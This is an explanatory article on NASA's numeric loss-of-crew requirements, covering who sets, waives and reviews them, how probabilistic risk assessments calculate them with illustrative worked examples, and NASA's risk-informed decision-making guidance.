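# NASA's numeric loss-of-crew requirements and risk-informed decision-making

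## Loss-of-crew requirements and who sets, meets and checks them

A loss-of-crew requirement is NASA's limit on the probability that a crewed mission kills or permanently disables someone aboard. The best-known limit, 1 in 270, comes from the Commercial Crew Program, for which Boeing and SpaceX built capsules to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It covers a 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry, according to the Space.com article *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*. A program would need hundreds of flights to check such a figure from its flight record, so analysts calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of the ways a flight can go wrong and how likely each one is.

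In 2017 NASA faced the possibility that its commercial crew vehicles would not meet their loss-of-crew requirement. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* (Foust, 2017) reported that in May Donald McErlean, a member of the outside panel that advises NASA on safety, said that "both contractors currently have a challenge to meet that precise number". NASA could send the companies back to redesign, change how crews used the capsules, relax the number, or have an official accept the shortfall in writing. By September 2018 executives of both companies said they believed their vehicles met the requirement, according to *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements*. The right response to a possible shortfall depends on what the number is for, and people in and around NASA have never quite agreed about that.

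### What the terms mean

NASA's current rulebook for lunar landers and other crewed systems beyond low Earth orbit is Bayt (2024), *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards*. Bayt defines loss of crew as death or permanently debilitating injury to one or more crewmembers, so an accident that kills one astronaut counts the same as an accident that kills four. Loss of mission means failing to complete the main objectives, which can happen without loss of crew, as it did on Apollo 13.

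*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) defines the threshold as the highest crew risk that NASA will tolerate for a type of mission, and the goal as the lower risk that NASA wants to reach in the long run. The two differ because new spacecraft are usually most dangerous on their first flights and get safer as engineers find and fix problems they missed.

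The program requirement is the figure that a particular vehicle must meet, and it should be stricter than the threshold. A risk model counts only foreseen accidents, so Dezfuli and colleagues propose subtracting a margin for the others. Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 1 in 100, or 0.010, and past experience suggests that unforeseen accidents could add 0.006. The risk from foreseen accidents can then be no more than 0.004, so the program requirement is 1 in 250.

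Bayt describes a more practical way to set a requirement. Programs must base it on an analysis of what is achievable for the mission, typically using the history of similar systems, and may add margin for later changes. The requirement therefore partly reflects what engineers think they can build. If a design misses it, the vehicle may be poor, or the estimate of what was achievable may have been wrong.

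The meaning of the thresholds has also shifted. Dezfuli and colleagues consider a system unsafe if it falls short of the minimum level of safety, and NASA uses that threshold as a criterion when it decides whether to buy a system. Bayt uses the term "Safety Reporting Threshold" for a level of risk at which somebody must notify the NASA Administrator, the head of the agency. Crossing it requires a discussion at that level but doesn't automatically stop the program.

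Human-rating is NASA's process for deciding that a spacecraft is fit to carry people. Bayt asks for a system that suits the humans who operate it, controls hazards "with sufficient certainty to be considered safe for human operations", and can recover the crew from dangerous situations as far as is practical. The process ends with a certificate from the NASA Associate Administrator. Bayt lists 23 items of evidence for that certificate, including the program's loss-of-crew requirement, flight tests, software checks and studies of human error. The certificate covers a design, so NASA still has to certify each flight as ready.

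A waiver is a written authorization that gives relief from a requirement. It leaves the requirement unchanged and records that a particular vehicle or mission does not meet it. This differs from rewriting the requirement, even if the same spacecraft flies in both cases.

### Who holds which powers

The program office runs the project. Bayt makes the program manager accountable for safety, cost, schedule and mission success, responsibilities that can conflict when a safety number is in doubt. The office also keeps the document that contains the number. Kathryn Lueders, who managed Commercial Crew, signed NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015), and its revision history lists a set of changes made mainly to alter the loss-of-crew value and how it is verified.

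Contractors must meet the requirements the program office writes. The catalogue entry for that document, listed under Bayt and Lueders, describes its requirements as mandatory for certification. NASA's control over the hardware varies by contract. SpaceX and Blue Origin design, build and own their lunar landers, and NASA buys the landings as a service, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. Bayt nonetheless expects NASA itself to verify the loss-of-crew figure and to give the companies reliability targets for their hardware.

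NASA also remains responsible when it buys a service. The inspector general, quoted by the space writer Leonard David, says that "NASA is ultimately responsible for ensuring crew safety". According to the same passage, NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's lander meets the requirement that the crew can override the automatic systems during descent. They are unlikely to find it easier to agree on a calculated probability, which they can't inspect as they can manual control.

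The Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, NASA's safety office, sits outside the program. It is responsible for NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), the directive that governs the Orion capsule and the Space Launch System, the rocket that launches it. NASA also has technical authorities, officials for engineering, safety, and health and medicine whose line of authority does not run through the program manager. They hold technical responsibility for setting, changing and waiving requirements in their areas.

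Under Bayt's rules for a waiver, the program manager cannot act alone if a lunar lander misses its loss-of-crew requirement. The associate administrator in charge of exploration systems must endorse the waiver and is accountable for accepting the risk. The chief of the safety office, the chief engineer, the chief health and medical officer and the director of Johnson Space Center in Houston must all concur, in person or through delegates.

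Three bodies check NASA's work but cannot make its decisions. One is the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress established in 1968, after the Apollo 1 fire, to give independent advice to the Administrator and to Congress, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. To prepare its yearly report, the panel holds quarterly public meetings, observes NASA's decision-making, and talks to managers, employees and contractors, according to its *Annual Report for 2024* (2025).

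The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's running list, *Recommendations*, includes a 2013 request for a firm loss-of-crew number for NASA's exploration program. NASA replied that October, the panel responded twice in 2014, and the entry is now closed. A 2015 recommendation about human spaceflight mishaps was still open when NASA last updated the list, in November 2023. The panel's power is roughly limited to making recommendations and keeping them open in public, sometimes for years. McErlean was using that power in 2017 when he reminded NASA that if it meant to accept a shortfall, it should do so formally, with the alternatives set out and the right people signing.

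The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in February 2017 that both companies could have trouble with the loss-of-crew requirement, as Foust notes. NASA's inspector general does similar work from inside the agency, and reported in *NASA’s Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* (2026) that NASA has no way to rescue a crew stranded in space or on the Moon. Such findings can embarrass NASA or prompt Congress to act, but neither office can grant a waiver or ground a spacecraft.

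### Tolerances and estimates

A threshold or a requirement is a tolerance: it expresses how much risk NASA is willing to take. NASA can change it with a signature, and no flight can prove it false. An estimate is a claim about how dangerous a vehicle actually is, and it can be badly wrong. Bill Gerstenmaier, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, said in a 2017 speech that the early Space Shuttle flights had carried a risk of about 1 in 12, while the models of the time had given figures between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000, as SpaceNews reported. Even the most pessimistic of those models was out by a factor of about forty. (The 1 in 12 is an estimate too, made with hindsight.)

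Press accounts and experts often mix the two kinds of number. In Foust's article, 1 in 270 is a "threshold" in the headline, a requirement in the text and a "stipulated goal" in a remark by McErlean. The contracts made it a requirement. The article then compares it with an estimate of the Shuttle's risk at retirement, 1 in 90. The two figures show only that NASA required a calculated risk one third as large, not that the capsules were three times as safe as the Shuttle.

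The lunar figures also need careful reading because Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives thresholds for the first two landings of Artemis, NASA's current Moon program, alongside figures for the risk that Apollo and Shuttle crews faced.

Accounts conflict on the requirement for Constellation, the Moon program that NASA cancelled in 2010. Aviation Week's *NASA Commercial Crew Risk Seen Higher Than Constellation* says 1 in 270 was a level set under that program. But Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts* describes 1 in 270 as more than twice as risky as the benchmark proposed for the vehicles after the Shuttle. There was probably more than one figure. In a 2011 interview that Boing Boing (2011) reprinted, Ed Mango of the Commercial Crew Program was asked about a requirement of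 1 in 1,000 and answered with the separate figures for ascent and entry that appear below.

| Program and scope | Figure | As a percentage | Kind of number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1 in 10 | 10% | Estimate | Spaceflight Now |
| Shuttle, early flights, models of the time | 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% to 0.02% | Estimate | SpaceNews |
| Shuttle, early flights, in hindsight | About 1 in 12 | 8.3% | Estimate | SpaceNews |
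| Shuttle, at retirement in 2011 | 1 in 90 | 1.1% | Estimate | Foust |
| Shuttle, "actual" risk | 1 in 70 | 1.4% | Close to the flight record: two fatal accidents in 135 missions | Spaceflight Now |
| Constellation | 1 in 270 | 0.37% | Tolerance, exact status unclear | Aviation Week |
| Commercial Crew, 210-day mission | 1 in 270 | 0.37% | Program requirement | Foust |
| Commercial Crew, ascent | 1 in 500 | 0.2% | Program requirement | Boing Boing |
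| Commercial Crew, entry | 1 in 500 | 0.2% | Program requirement | Boing Boing |
| Orion capsule, first crewed flight | 1 in 240 | 0.42% | "Design guidance", not a standard for the whole mission | Fox Business |
| Artemis, first two landings, lunar operations | 1 in 40 | 2.5% | Threshold | Spaceflight Now |
| Artemis, first two landings, launch to splashdown | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | Threshold | Spaceflight Now |

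Some of these figures constrain each other. Mango explained that NASA set separate limits for ascent and entry so that a company with an excellent ascent could not skimp on protecting the crew during the return. Small probabilities roughly add, so a capsule that only just met both 1-in-500 limits would have a combined risk of about 1 in 250. That is already worse than the whole-mission requirement of 1 in 270, without counting any risk in orbit. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* gives the rule as 1 in 500 "during launch and reentry", which a reader could take for one combined limit, leaving about 1 in 590 for the months in orbit. Mango's version is more reliable because he worked on the program and said explicitly that the limits were independent.

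For the Moon landings, the same subtraction gives a risk of 1 in 120 for the launch, the trip out and the trip home combined. NASA is therefore prepared to accept about three times as much risk during lunar operations as in the rest of the journey.

### Three views of what the number is for

Imagine that the analysts finish their work on a new capsule and get 1 in 200, against a requirement of 1 in 270.

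On one view, officials should weigh the number with everything else they know when making a decision. They would want to know what drives the 1 in 200, how uncertain it is and what it would cost to improve, and may then reasonably decide to fly. Bayt's warning that calculated values are "not by themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe" supports this view. Guidance from NASA (2025) also leans toward a "risk-informed" approach and away from compliance with prescribed requirements.

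Others hold that the number is a limit. In their view, NASA stated in advance the risk it would tolerate, the capsule exceeds that risk, and so the capsule has to change. If NASA relaxes the limit whenever a design misses it, they argue, the next contractor has little reason to work hard to meet it. McErlean gave some evidence for this when he told the 2017 meeting that the requirement had pushed both companies to make their vehicles considerably safer than they might otherwise have been.

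The remaining view is that design rules come first. People who hold it would ask whether the capsule can survive any single failure without a catastrophe (Bayt requires at least that much, with some exemptions), whether it has proper margins, and whether engineers have tested it as they mean to fly it. Gerstenmaier worried that pursuing a better number could make a spacecraft more dangerous, because a backup system that improves the calculated risk also adds complexity and new ways to fail. An engineer with this view would treat a figure of 1 in 200 as a reason to examine the design more closely, but would have kept examining it even at 1 in 300.

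## How a loss-of-crew probability is calculated

In 2006 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel complained that, before a recent Shuttle launch, NASA managers had concentrated on two of the 569 hazards that could destroy the vehicle, and that nobody had assessed the overall likelihood that any of them would. *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy* (Groen 2011) reproduces the complaint. Frank Groen worked in NASA's safety office, which by then was promoting probabilistic risk assessment as a way to consider all the hazards together.

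In a NASA overview of the method, Boyer (2018) explains that analysts work in "failure space", modeling how a system can fail, whereas designers usually think about how it succeeds.

### Deciding what to count

Analysts following NASA's procedures for the method (NASA, 2004) define their objective and study the system before they identify what could go wrong. The objective matters because one capsule can have several loss-of-crew figures, depending on what the analysts include.

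Under the September 2017 revision of NASA's Commercial Crew requirements document, for example, analysts must count faults that begin in the company's own vehicle, from when the crew board before launch until they get out after landing. They must leave out space station precautions, such as inspecting a docked capsule's heat shield. The limit on the resulting probability is 1 in 200, and the clause doesn't mention the familiar 1 in 270. NASA had rewritten the clause in 2015 so that the figure would measure how well the design itself withstands orbital debris. If a capsule only just met both limits, precautions outside the vehicle would account for the difference of about 0.0013.

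The Orion capsule's 1 in 240 has a different scope again: NASA told Fox Business that it did not reflect launch hazards.

### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts start with initiating events, the first things to go wrong, such as an engine losing thrust, a fire starting in the cabin, or debris hitting the capsule. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a later safeguard could work or fail. Every path ends in an outcome, such as a mission that continues, a mission lost with the crew alive, or a lost crew.

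Suppose an engine loses thrust during the climb. To survive, the crew need the computers to detect the failure in time, the escape motors to pull the capsule clear, the parachutes to open and the rescuers to arrive. If those steps work 97%, 98%, 97% and 98% of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, the whole abort works just over 90% of the time, and the crew are lost in almost one abort out of ten. The numbers in this example and the later ones are illustrative, except where a source is named.

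Analysts use a fault tree to work out each of those percentages. They start with a failure, such as parachutes that don't open, and work backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If any one of several faults is enough to cause the failure, their probabilities roughly add. If two faults must happen together, their probabilities multiply, as long as the faults are independent. The tree stops at basic events, which are failures simple enough to estimate directly.

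The assumption that failures are independent is often the weakest part of the calculation. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* describes two valves on redundant lines that have a similar design and manufacturer, the same workload and the same environment. Whatever jams one may well jam the other. If each valve fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. But if 5% of each valve's failures come from a cause that disables both, the pair fails about once in 20,000 uses, roughly fifty times as often. An analyst who ignores shared causes will greatly overestimate how much the backups reduce risk.

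### Where the inputs come from

If a component has a long enough record, analysts can use its failure rate. Dezfuli and colleagues call this the actuarial method. New spacecraft have no such record as whole vehicles, so analysts calculate most of the risk from modelled scenarios. For minor hazards they may use an upper bound, as long as those hazards together contribute little to the total risk.

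Most components have some record, but not a long one, so analysts combine the data with judgment. NASA's *Crew Transportation Technical Management Processes* requires companies to report "Bayesian uncertainties" with their estimates. In a Bayesian calculation, an analyst starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose engineers think a new valve fails about once in 200 uses, and they give that opinion as much weight as 200 trials with one failure. If the valve then passes 300 tests in a row, the revised estimate is one failure in 500 uses. The test record alone would give a failure rate of zero, which is implausible. However, the revised estimate still depends partly on the engineers' original opinion.

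Some inputs are assumptions. If a fault in orbit left a capsule unable to bring its crew home, another capsule would have to fetch them. NASA had not finalized its plans for such rescues, so under the 2017 requirements, companies had to assume that a rescue mission would be between 97% and 99% effective, with every value in that range equally likely. They had to multiply this figure by the chance of a successful re-entry.

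The assumption of rescue can greatly reduce the calculated risk. If a capsule has a 1 in 200 chance of stranding its crew, then without rescue that hazard alone exceeds the whole allowance of 1 in 270. If rescue is 98% effective and re-entry succeeds 999 times in 1,000, the same hazard adds only about 1 in 9,500. The companies could count this reduction before NASA had settled how it would carry out a rescue.

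### Aborts and the sum over the mission

Analysts add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a lost crew, usually by phase of flight. If a rocket fails on one ascent in 100 and the capsule's abort system works 90% of the time, ascent kills or disables someone on one flight in 1,000. The table shows the sum of this risk, a risk of 0.0017 in orbit and a risk of 0.001 during entry, along with the same calculation for a less effective abort system.

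| Phase (illustrative) | Abort works 90% of the time | Abort works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent: 0.01 × chance that the abort fails | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Orbit | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Entry | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Total | 0.0037, or about 1 in 270 | 0.0047, or about 1 in 213 |

A crew lost during ascent never faces the risks of descent, but correcting for that changes the first total only from 1 in 270 to 1 in 271.

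The abort system has a large effect because its chance of failing is multiplied by the rocket's failure rate, the biggest number in the calculation. To get back to 1 in 270 with the weaker abort, the company would have to halve the rocket's failure rate. The abort's effectiveness is also hard to measure, since a company can stage only a few realistic aborts. In the earlier chain of safeguards, the abort's success rate drops from 90% to 80% if the computers notice the failure in time in 86% of cases instead of 97%, a difference few test programs could detect.

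The split between phases in the first column matches limits that NASA once set. NASA's *CCTS Certification Requirements* (2010), as quoted in *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk*, allowed 1 in 1,000 for ascent, 1 in 1,000 for entry and 1 in 270 overall, which leaves 0.0017 for orbit. The 2017 requirements set 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined, which equals the sum of the two earlier limits. The written requirements therefore support Aviation Week's version of the rule over Ed Mango's, and Mango may have misspoken in the interview that Boing Boing reprinted.

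Mango saw separate limits for ascent and entry as a safeguard, and the combined limit removed it. Companies still had to calculate the risk of each phase separately, but NASA checked only the sum, so a very safe ascent could make up for a riskier entry.

A company can count aborts and other emergency equipment in the loss-of-crew calculation, but not toward meeting NASA's failure tolerance rules, which require a vehicle to survive a given number of failures. NASA explains that emergency systems are for when the first line of defense has already failed. Even a successful abort can leave the crew far from the planned landing site, in what the document calls "a survival situation".

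A successful abort also counts as a loss of mission, and the 2017 limit on the probability of losing a mission was 1 in 55, or about 0.018. The rocket in the example fails once in 100 ascents, which accounts for more than half of that limit however well its abort system protects the crew.

Besides the total probability for the mission, NASA requires a risk profile, a list of contributors whose probabilities together equal that total. Engineers can use the profile during design to see where a change would help most. In the example, they would learn that perfecting the entry system could lower the total by at most 0.001.

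### The mean and the spread

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so analysts describe each one with a range of possible values, some more likely than others. A computer then often picks a value for every input, uses the model to calculate the total risk, and repeats the process thousands of times. The result is a distribution, which shows how likely the analysts think each level of risk is.

Analysts can get very different figures from the same distribution, depending on how they summarize it. Suppose it is lognormal, a lopsided shape with a long tail toward high risk, which analysts often use for failure rates. The median might be 1 in 400, so the true risk is as likely to be above that as below it. If the tail is long enough, the mean, or average, would be 1 in 270. The 95th percentile, which analysts think the true risk has only a 5% chance of exceeding, would then be about 1 in 93.

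This capsule meets a limit of 1 in 270 because NASA applies the limit to the mean. However, the analysts calculate about a one-in-three chance that the true risk is worse than that. Dezfuli and colleagues trace the use of the mean to a 2011 decision memorandum for the NASA Administrator, and the Commercial Crew requirements follow the same practice.

Using the mean at least makes uncertainty count against a design. If the analysts were less sure of their inputs, the median could stay at 1 in 400 while the mean rose to 1 in 195, and the capsule would fail the requirement. More testing could then bring the mean back within the limit without any change to the hardware, if the results were good. The mean is also convenient because the means for ascent, orbit and entry add up to the mean for the mission, which isn't true of medians or percentiles.

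What it leaves out is how confident anyone should be that the vehicle meets the limit. In 2009 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel asked NASA to state acceptable risk levels "including confidence intervals", and the human-rating rules that Groen quotes required programs to specify a degree of certainty. The Commercial Crew document does this for other requirements. Simulations of the trip to the station, for instance, must show a 99.73% chance of success with at least 90% confidence. For loss of crew it specifies only the mean. (A performance commitment, which NASA's decision guidance uses, starts instead from the chance of a miss that a decision-maker will tolerate.)

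### Scenarios that nobody modelled

The spread covers only uncertainty about what is in the model. If analysts overlooked a way the capsule could fail, that failure adds nothing to the mean or the 95th percentile. They call this the completeness problem, and Groen says many accident scenarios cannot be modelled explicitly.

According to Dezfuli and colleagues, the scenarios that tend to be missing from the calculation often involve interactions between parts of the vehicle that were designed to have little to do with each other, or weaknesses in the organization that builds and flies it. For example, the crew of the Shuttle Columbia died during re-entry because foam from the external tank had punctured the wing. Tests of separate subsystems rarely expose such interactions, and testing a complete vehicle in flight conditions is usually too expensive to do often. Engineers have noticed some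 of the missing scenarios but underestimate how likely or how severe they are.

When engineers discover a new way the crew could be lost, they add it to the model and the calculated risk goes up, even though the vehicle is no more dangerous than before. The crew are probably better off, because engineers can now fix the problem.

### Which flight the number describes

Groen distinguishes three bases for a loss-of-crew estimate. A first-flight estimate is for a vehicle that has not yet been shown to work in flight. An operational estimate is for a vehicle whose ability to carry out the mission has been validated. A "design capability" estimate assumes that only uncontrollable risks remain, as might be true of a mature system whose flaws engineers have found and corrected. According to Groen, past programs used design capability.

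For a new vehicle, these estimates can be far apart. Groen attributes most of the risk in a new design to lack of validation, meaning that engineers have not yet confirmed that the vehicle behaves as they believe it does. Random failures, which fault trees handle well, account for less of the risk.

A NASA review of the Shuttle's flight experience, which Dezfuli and colleagues cite, found that the risk from unknown and underappreciated scenarios was at first at least three times the risk from known ones. The capsule in the worked example has a modelled risk of 0.0037. Suppose there is also a 2.2% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill the crew on half of its flights. That adds 0.011 to the risk of the first flight, about three times the modelled risk. Each safe flight makes the flaw less likely, because a flawed capsule would probably have crashed by then.

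| Basis | What the estimate includes | Risk for the same capsule (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | Modelled risk and the full chance of a hidden flaw | About 1 in 68 |
| Operational flight | Modelled risk and what remains of that chance after five safe flights | About 1 in 247 |
| Design capability | Modelled risk only | About 1 in 270 |

Groen says that the estimated risk of a new vehicle starts very high and then falls faster than in the usual statistical models of improvement. This happens in the example because the flaw is so deadly that a few flights are enough to reveal it. Suppose instead that there is a 55% chance of a subtler flaw, one that kills the crew on one flight in 50. The first-flight risk is again 1 in 68, but after five safe flights it has improved only to about 1 in 70. A short run of safe flights is therefore good evidence against gross flaws but rather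 weak evidence against subtler ones like the Shuttle's, which destroyed Challenger on the program's 25th flight and Columbia on its 113th.

So "meets 1 in 270" can mean at least two things. On the design-capability basis, the capsule should reach that level of risk once its flaws are gone. On the stricter first-flight basis, the next crew to launch faces a risk no higher than 1 in 270. If the Shuttle's early ratio applied, meeting the first-flight basis would require a modelled risk of about 1 in 1,080, a quarter of the stated limit.

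The Commercial Crew figure probably has the weaker meaning. The 2011 memorandum called for methods similar to those of the Shuttle, station and Constellation programs, and under the 2017 requirements, companies must count faults without adding any allowance for undiscovered flaws. Yet Dezfuli and colleagues say that NASA's thresholds are meant to refer to a system's actual risk, including the risk from unmodelled scenarios. The program therefore seems to have compared a calculation for a mature vehicle with a tolerance that applies from the first flight. Groen noted that in 2011 people were still debating whether to close such gaps with allowances, discount factors or new kinds of model.

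The design-capability figure is still useful for comparing designs. When an engineer is choosing between two parachute systems, a large, rough allowance for hidden flaws would obscure the difference in safety between them. But an official deciding whether to put astronauts on the first flight needs the first-flight figure, most of which is a guess about flaws that nobody has found yet.

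## The view that risk estimates should inform a decision, not make it

If most of the risk on a first flight comes from flaws that nobody has found, an official can't base the decision on a loss-of-crew estimate alone. Under NASA's guidance, officials should treat the estimate as one input and debate the options before anyone chooses. The *NASA Risk-Informed Decision Making Handbook* (Dezfuli, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) explains how to do this. Homayoon Dezfuli, who managed the project at NASA headquarters, was also the lead author of the 2014 paper on thresholds and goals, so he evidently thought NASA could set limits and still deliberate.

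Dezfuli and colleagues contrast "risk-informed" decisions with "risk-based" ones, which would rest on technical analysis alone. They object to relying on analysis alone because technical information always has gaps and because decision-making is "an inherently subjective, values-based enterprise". Better models could narrow the gaps, but even a perfect model of a capsule wouldn't determine how much money, delay or lost science a given reduction in crew risk is worth.

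### Why NASA wanted a separate process for choosing

Until 2008, risk management at NASA meant continuous risk management, in which a project team tracks and reduces the risks of a plan already chosen. In December 2008, NASA added risk-informed decision-making (RIDM) for choosing the plan, according to *Achieving a Risk-informed Decision-making Environment at NASA* (Dezfuli 2010). Early choices create risks that a team may then spend years trying to remove. Dezfuli and colleagues write that programs had also gone wrong because stakeholders expected more than the available resources could deliver and officials misunderstood the risks of what they had promised.

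In 2006, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel criticized Shuttle managers for concentrating on two hazards out of 569. That focus could have missed most of the danger. Suppose each of those two hazards had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the vehicle, and each of the other 567 had a 1 in 100,000 chance. The two larger risks would add up to 0.002 and the smaller ones to about 0.0057, so eliminating both large hazards would remove only about a quarter of the total risk.

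Dezfuli and colleagues describe a kind of overconfidence in which people who face many uncertainties focus on the few they know best and neglect the rest. Estimating the total risk helps correct for this, even if no one treats the estimate as a limit.

### From objectives to a risk analysis

The process has six steps, which Dezfuli and colleagues illustrate with an invented mission to put a plutonium-powered scientific spacecraft into orbit around "Planet X".

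In step 1, the team finds out what people want from the mission and turns each objective into something it can measure. Scientists want data from Planet X, environmental groups worry that the mission could contaminate it, and NASA's support offices want to keep their skills and facilities. On a crewed mission, the team might use the probability of loss of crew to measure how well it keeps astronauts safe and healthy. That probability measures the danger to their lives directly, but their general health only roughly. If an objective has no natural unit, as with stakeholder support, the team can make up a scale from 1 to 5.

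The measures should describe what NASA wants to achieve and leave open how to achieve it. Dezfuli and colleagues therefore treat design standards as a means to safety, and not necessarily the best one. Engineers who put design rules first would disagree.

Some measures also have hard limits, called imposed constraints, and an option that can't meet them is infeasible. The spacecraft must be ready within 55 months, cost no more than $500 million, collect at least six months of data and have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating the planet. (The contamination figure starts out as a "goal" but is a constraint by the time the analysts use it, so analysts as well as the press can confuse the two.) This view of risk estimates therefore allows limits. But Dezfuli and colleagues say that it is difficult to set a constraint on crew safety in advance, even though they call it one of NASA's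 top priorities.

Step 2 is to compile the options. Teams can lay out the possible design choices as a branching tree, then prune the branches that plainly won't work. For Planet X, this leaves four designs. The spacecraft can brake into orbit with an engine or by slowing down in the planet's atmosphere ("aerocapture"), and it can carry a basic or an advanced set of instruments. If the team overlooks a good option at this step, the later analysis won't include it.

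In step 3, analysts set up the analysis framework and choose their methods. The effort should match the stakes, so a decision about one component may need only a rough estimate, while the choice of a launch vehicle may justify a full probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts also focus on the differences between the options. If every capsule faces the same hazard, a simple, cautious estimate is usually enough, unless the hazard could make a design exceed a limit.

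Step 4 is the analysis, which gives a range of possible results for each option on each measure. Analysts can stop refining it once further work is unlikely to change the choice. They need to be careful with overlapping ranges, because one option can still be safer than the other. For example, two capsules might each have a loss-of-crew risk between 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 because of the same uncertainty about orbital debris. If the capsules are identical except that one has a stronger heat shield, that one is safer however much debris there turns out to be. Analysts can show this by calculating the difference in risk between the two designs directly.

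The analysts write up their results in a document called the Technical Basis for Deliberation. Dezfuli and colleagues say that a decision made without this information is not risk-informed, but that having it does not guarantee a risk-informed decision, since officials may still ignore it.

### Performance commitments

In step 5, the team works out a performance commitment for each option, which is a level of performance that NASA could promise with a stated chance of missing it. The team uses the same chance, called the risk tolerance, for every option so that officials can compare commitments that are equally likely to be met.

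In a hypothetical comparison of two capsules with lognormal risk ranges, design A has a median loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 400 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 200. Design B has a median of 1 in 330 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 275. An official who accepts a 5% chance of missing the commitment can promise a risk no worse than 1 in 200 for A and 1 in 275 for B. B supports the stronger promise even though its median is worse, because engineers understand its risk better.

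| Chance of missing the commitment (illustrative) | Commitment for A | Commitment for B | Stronger promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 275 | B |
| 20% | 1 in 281 | 1 in 301 | B |
| 30% | 1 in 321 | 1 in 311 | A |
| 50% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 330 | A |

The Commercial Crew rule, which uses the mean, would favor A. A's mean risk is about 1 in 366, against 1 in 328 for B, and both designs meet the limit of 1 in 270. But A has about an 18% chance of being worse than 1 in 270, and B has less than a 4% chance. Dezfuli and colleagues prefer commitments over means partly because a mean doesn't show the chance of exceeding a limit.

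Which capsule is better depends on the official's aim. An official who wants to lose as few astronauts as possible has a good reason to choose A, because the expected number of lost crews over a long series of flights depends on the mean. B is better for an official who has told Congress that the risk will be no worse than 1 in 270 and wants to be right. Officials can't use the calculation to choose between those aims. Dezfuli and colleagues recommend considering average performance alongside the commitments.

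Most decisions involve several commitments, which the team sets in order, each on the assumption that NASA meets the earlier ones. For Planet X, the risk tolerances are 3% for schedule, 27% for cost, 10% for the amount of data and 15% for contamination. The chance of meeting all four commitments is 0.97 × 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 54%. NASA would therefore have about a 46% chance of missing at least one, even though three of the four tolerances look fairly cautious.

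### What deliberation can weigh

Step 6 is to deliberate, select an option and record the reasons. The decision-maker, or someone they appoint, brings together experts and people who disagree about the options. Dezfuli and colleagues want partisans included because each will look for flaws in the others' ideas.

The group can look beyond the commitments, since two capsules with the same commitment may differ in how bad the remaining 5% of cases could be. If A's wide range comes from a lack of tests, NASA might pay for more tests before rejecting it. The group can also consider how much control NASA has over each risk. Its members might prefer an unfinished technology that their own engineers can work on to a material that may be unavailable for reasons they can't influence.

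They can also discuss institutional effects, since one option may preserve expertise inside NASA and another may help a regional economy. Considering these effects is harder to defend when lives are at stake. An astronaut could reasonably object to flying in a riskier capsule that was chosen to support local jobs. The best reply is probably that such considerations influence decisions anyway, and that it is better for people to raise them in a meeting where others can challenge them.

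For Planet X, the group drops both designs with advanced instruments because they are too likely to exceed $500 million. Of the two that remain, the design that brakes with an engine has a 25% chance of missing at least one of the four limits, and the one that uses aerocapture has an 18% chance. A rule that minimized this chance would select aerocapture, but aerocapture is a new technology. If it works, it could save money on this mission and later ones. If it fails, NASA loses its only near-term opportunity to collect important data about the planet. Dezfuli and colleagues call this a difficult decision and do not say which design the official picks.

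### Choosing a design and then building it

After NASA chooses a design, the project team begins continuous risk management. The team receives a list of the design's main risks and tries to reduce them as work proceeds.

It works toward requirements, which are distinct from commitments. Systems engineers consider the commitments when they write the requirements, but they may choose different figures. If they set a requirement of 1 in 300 for design B, then B starts with about a one in five chance of missing it, based on the ranges above. The team then has to reduce that chance on a schedule, with checks at the project's main reviews.

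If the team finds that it can't meet a requirement, it passes the problem up to managers who can change the requirement. They can relax it and let work continue, or keep it and send the team back to step 1, where it may find a different design. Dezfuli and colleagues ask for a fresh risk analysis at this point, partly so that money already spent doesn't sway the choice.

On the risk-informed view, if a spacecraft is forecast to miss its loss-of-crew requirement, as happened in Commercial Crew in 2017, NASA should decide what to do using what it knows by then, including why the design fell short and what the alternatives would cost. People who see the number as a fixed limit would want the consequence settled beforehand.

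### Risk leadership and the 2024 handbook

The handbooks are guidance, but NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) are mandatory for its employees. The requirements keep both processes, one for making a choice and one for carrying it out, and they make one named official, rather than a committee, accountable for each decision to accept a risk.

Senior executives are also asked to set out principles of "risk leadership". They decide on a risk posture, meaning how much risk NASA is willing to take to achieve an activity's objectives, and managers use it to set tolerances for particular projects. One stated purpose is to speed up decisions. A manager who knows how much risk the agency will accept can take an opportunity without asking again each time.

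The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) builds its guidance around these ideas. It keeps the six steps but rearranges them somewhat. Performance commitments are now performance targets, which the team develops during deliberation, and the last step now explicitly includes accepting the risk of the chosen option.

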